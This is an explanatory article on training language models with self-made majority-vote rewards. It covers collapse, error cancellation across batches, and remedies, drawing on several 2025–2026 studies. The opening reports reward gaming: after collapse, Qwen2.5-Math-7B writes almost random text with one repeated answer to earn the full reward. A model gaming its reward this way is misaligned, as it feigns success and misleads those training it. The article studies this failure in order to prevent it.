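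Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that after collapse, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the full reward because every vote is unanimous. Sharpening alone doesn't explain why the answer was the same across questions, since a model could also earn the full reward by settling on a different answer for each question.

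Starting models differ greatly in how long they train before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a small Qwen model already trained on reasoning transcripts kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short majority-vote run to choose a model for reinforcement learning, which takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. The test defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, so measuring it requires true answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

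### Right rewards from wrong labels

The early gains are puzzling because the labels can be very poor. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong answer still earns the correct reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong label, which they call a "lucky hit". This happened often because the model's answers varied so much that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

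For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 204. Out of 16 attempts, three give 70, one gives 204, and the other twelve give twelve different wrong answers. The most common answer, 70, becomes the label, so the three 70s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 204 wrongly gets 0. The other twelve correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right.

This is weaker evidence of a good reward than it seems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right only about 13% of the time at the start, so a checker that rejected everything would have been right about 87% of the time. In the example, the true positive rate is zero and the false positive rate is 3 out of 15, so J is −0.2. Group-based training would make 70 more likely and 204 less likely. As with a wrong answer key, J is negative whenever the majority label is wrong, no matter how many of the rewards are correct.

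The useful signal must therefore come from questions with a correct label, where the majority-vote reward equals the true reward. This does not explain why the other questions, nearly two thirds of the total at the start, do so little damage.

### Why errors can cancel across a batch

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) look for the explanation in how training combines questions. Each question contributes a *gradient*, the direction in which it would change the model's parameters. Training adds up the gradients from a batch of perhaps 256 questions and makes one update, which affects the answers to every question because all questions use the same parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers.

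The update from majority votes can then be split into two parts:

vote update = (1 − s) × true update + m

The true update is the one that correct labels would have produced. The *shrinkage*, s, is the fraction of that update that is lost when votes replace correct labels, and it mostly slows learning. The *misdirection*, m, is the rest of the update that the votes produce. It is at right angles to the true update and changes what the model learns.

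When gradients from many questions are added together, the part they share grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Going from 64 questions to 256 makes the shared part four times as large but only doubles the unrelated part. If correct labels produce gradients with a common direction and wrong labels produce errors without one, the errors become relatively smaller as the batch grows. This works at any rate of wrong labels, although a higher rate needs a larger batch.

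The measurements support both conditions. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients of different questions had a small but consistent similarity. The similarity between errors from wrong votes was 30 to 60 times smaller, about the same as for random rewards. The common direction began to outweigh the errors at around 40 to 50 questions. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and a mixture of right and wrong attempts. By a first-order estimate, the vote update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because of the other questions' contributions.

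Wilson and colleagues ran a controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern. They started with correct verdicts and reversed some, either at random or by a fixed rule. For every question, the rule rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table compares the direction of each expected update with that of the true update, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

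| Verdicts reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Random reversals only shrink the update, by the factor J from the theory of random errors. The shared rule trains the model to write shorter answers, and with 30% of verdicts reversed, the update points away from the true update. Majority votes behaved like random reversals. They gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers and scored 0.997. Across all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, the update's direction was indistinguishable from the true one.

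A good direction at the start doesn't guarantee a good outcome, however. An ordinary reward model scored 0.98 on the same measure, and self-certainty scored 0.97 after an adjustment for length, yet long training on rewards of both kinds goes wrong. (On two Llama models, adjusted self-certainty scored only 0.76 and 0.79.)

The same applies to majority votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with true answers. After 20 updates, the update from votes still delivered 98% of the update from true answers and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. But training on true answers improved the model more. On MATH-500, a majority vote over 64 answers was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes, and 84.5% after training on true answers.

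The difference was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with training on majority votes and 26.2 points with training on true answers. Majority-vote training therefore achieved nine tenths of the improvement that true answers gave in single-attempt accuracy, but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority-vote accuracy. Larger batches didn't close the gap. One possible cause is that errors accumulate between updates. Over nine updates, they grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 updates, so they provide little evidence about the collapse that other researchers saw after hundreds.

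### What the two accounts predict

The sharpening account treats each question separately, while Wilson and colleagues treat the batch as a whole. The two lead to different expectations.

| | Each question separately | The batch as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a wrong majority answer | The model becomes more certain of the wrong answer | Other questions may correct it |
| Limit on accuracy after training | The accuracy of the original model's votes | No fixed limit, if errors differ between questions |
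| Main cause of failure | The model is often confidently wrong | Many questions share the same kind of error |

Several results favour the batch account for early training. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes. Sharpening each question separately can't achieve this. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer was wrong at first on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the other 68 changed from right to wrong.

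Even He and colleagues found that training on one problem can change a model's answers to others. They trained a model on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right. Their 25 single-problem runs fit the sharpening account so well partly because each batch contained only one problem.

But most of the gain came from sharpening, meaning that the model gave its majority answer more often. On the same 134 problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose only from 50.3% to 58.5%.

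Neither account on its own explains why a model ends up giving the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism that connects them. Some parameters push the answers to all questions in the same direction, for example toward a certain number or format. Every question adds to the training signal for this shared tendency, while the tendencies specific to each question receive only a small share. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so a small shared bias has more time to grow and override the individual answers. In a simplified mathematical model with one particular setting, training was stable below about 536 questions, and above that number accuracy fell from 80% to chance.

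Ding also tested this in a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of digits. A design that removed the common direction never collapsed, and collapse returned when the direction was added back. The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. It predicted almost no risk for one network because that network started out so confident, but the network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. No experiment has tested the mechanism on a pretrained language model. If it applies there, errors in the votes cancel at first, but training gradually introduces errors that voting can't cancel.

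### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

One remedy is to take the labels from an earlier version of the model. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on each question and kept those labels throughout training. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that starts giving the same answer to every question loses reward instead of gaining it.

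Fixed labels from the original model may slow learning. At update 20 of the run by Wilson and colleagues, these labels were almost as accurate as current votes (33% against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes. This measures one moment in a run trained on current votes, so it doesn't contradict the good final results with fixed labels. A team planning a long training run has more reason to accept slower learning.

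Small datasets also prevent collapse. He and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 600 and found that training on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With 32 questions, the run is stable largely because learning stops. The model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a question, so every answer in a group earns the same reward and training has nothing more to change. The result therefore may not contradict the advice of Wilson and colleagues to use fresh and varied questions.

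Even training on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved scores on two competition benchmarks. Some of that improvement may come from learning the answer format, which a model can do even from wrong labels. For a small set of questions, the relevant baseline is majority voting without training. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the test questions improved only modestly on the original model's majority vote.

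Training can continue for longer on easier questions. The same researchers kept the one-third of their questions on which the model's votes were most decisive, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. This considerably delayed the collapse, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data. They also showed that labelling a 1% sample of the questions was enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at about the same time on every benchmark.

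A team without labels can still monitor the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each question and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can show that the votes are settling on an answer, but not whether that answer is right. Ding tried a bonus for varying answers across questions. The bonus stopped the small network from giving every question the same answer, but the network then learned another arbitrary pattern, and accuracy still fell to chance.

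Correcting a shared mistake takes information from outside, though not necessarily much of it. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to add a little:

- **A proof assistant.** Lean checked only the majority answer to each question. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 35.40 with this reward and 35.56 with true answers, and two other models showed similar results.
- **Bought labels.** True answers for 20% of the questions prevented collapse when the researchers chose the questions deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
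- **An unreliable tool.** Only 25–39% of the answers that a tool-based checker approved were right. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made training worse.

The last result is possible because a check only has to favour the right answer over the leading wrong one to improve a label. Suppose a wrong answer has four votes, the right one has three, and three other wrong answers have one each. The tool approves two votes for the right answer, one for the leading wrong answer, and all three for the others, so only a third of its approvals are right. If approved votes count three times, the right answer wins by seven to six. If the tool approves none of the votes for the right answer, weighting still keeps them in the count, whereas discarding unapproved votes would remove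 them.

### When to use self-made rewards

The following order of decisions fits the evidence so far:

1. If an accurate outside check is affordable for every answer, use it. If it is affordable only for some, use it on majority answers or on questions chosen for the purpose, and let votes supply the other rewards.
2. Otherwise, label a few hundred representative questions. Compare the accuracy of single answers with that of a vote. The difference is roughly what sharpening can gain, so if it is small, majority-vote training has little to offer.
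3. Read the questions where the vote is wrong. If the mistakes have little in common, they may largely cancel. If many come from the same misconception, format or habit, correct that with outside feedback first.
4. If only a small, fixed set of questions matters, try plain voting before training. Training makes more sense when the model will answer many similar questions and voting each time would use too much computation.
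5. For a larger run, begin with questions on which the votes are decisive, and consider labels from the original model. Stop when accuracy on the labelled questions peaks, even if the reward is still rising.
6. Prefer votes to confidence when software can compare the answers. If a confidence reward is the only option, watch for shrinking answers and repetition from the start.
7. For open-ended writing, have the model judge answers against written principles, and regularly compare its choices with people's. Don't use its approval alone as evidence of improvement.
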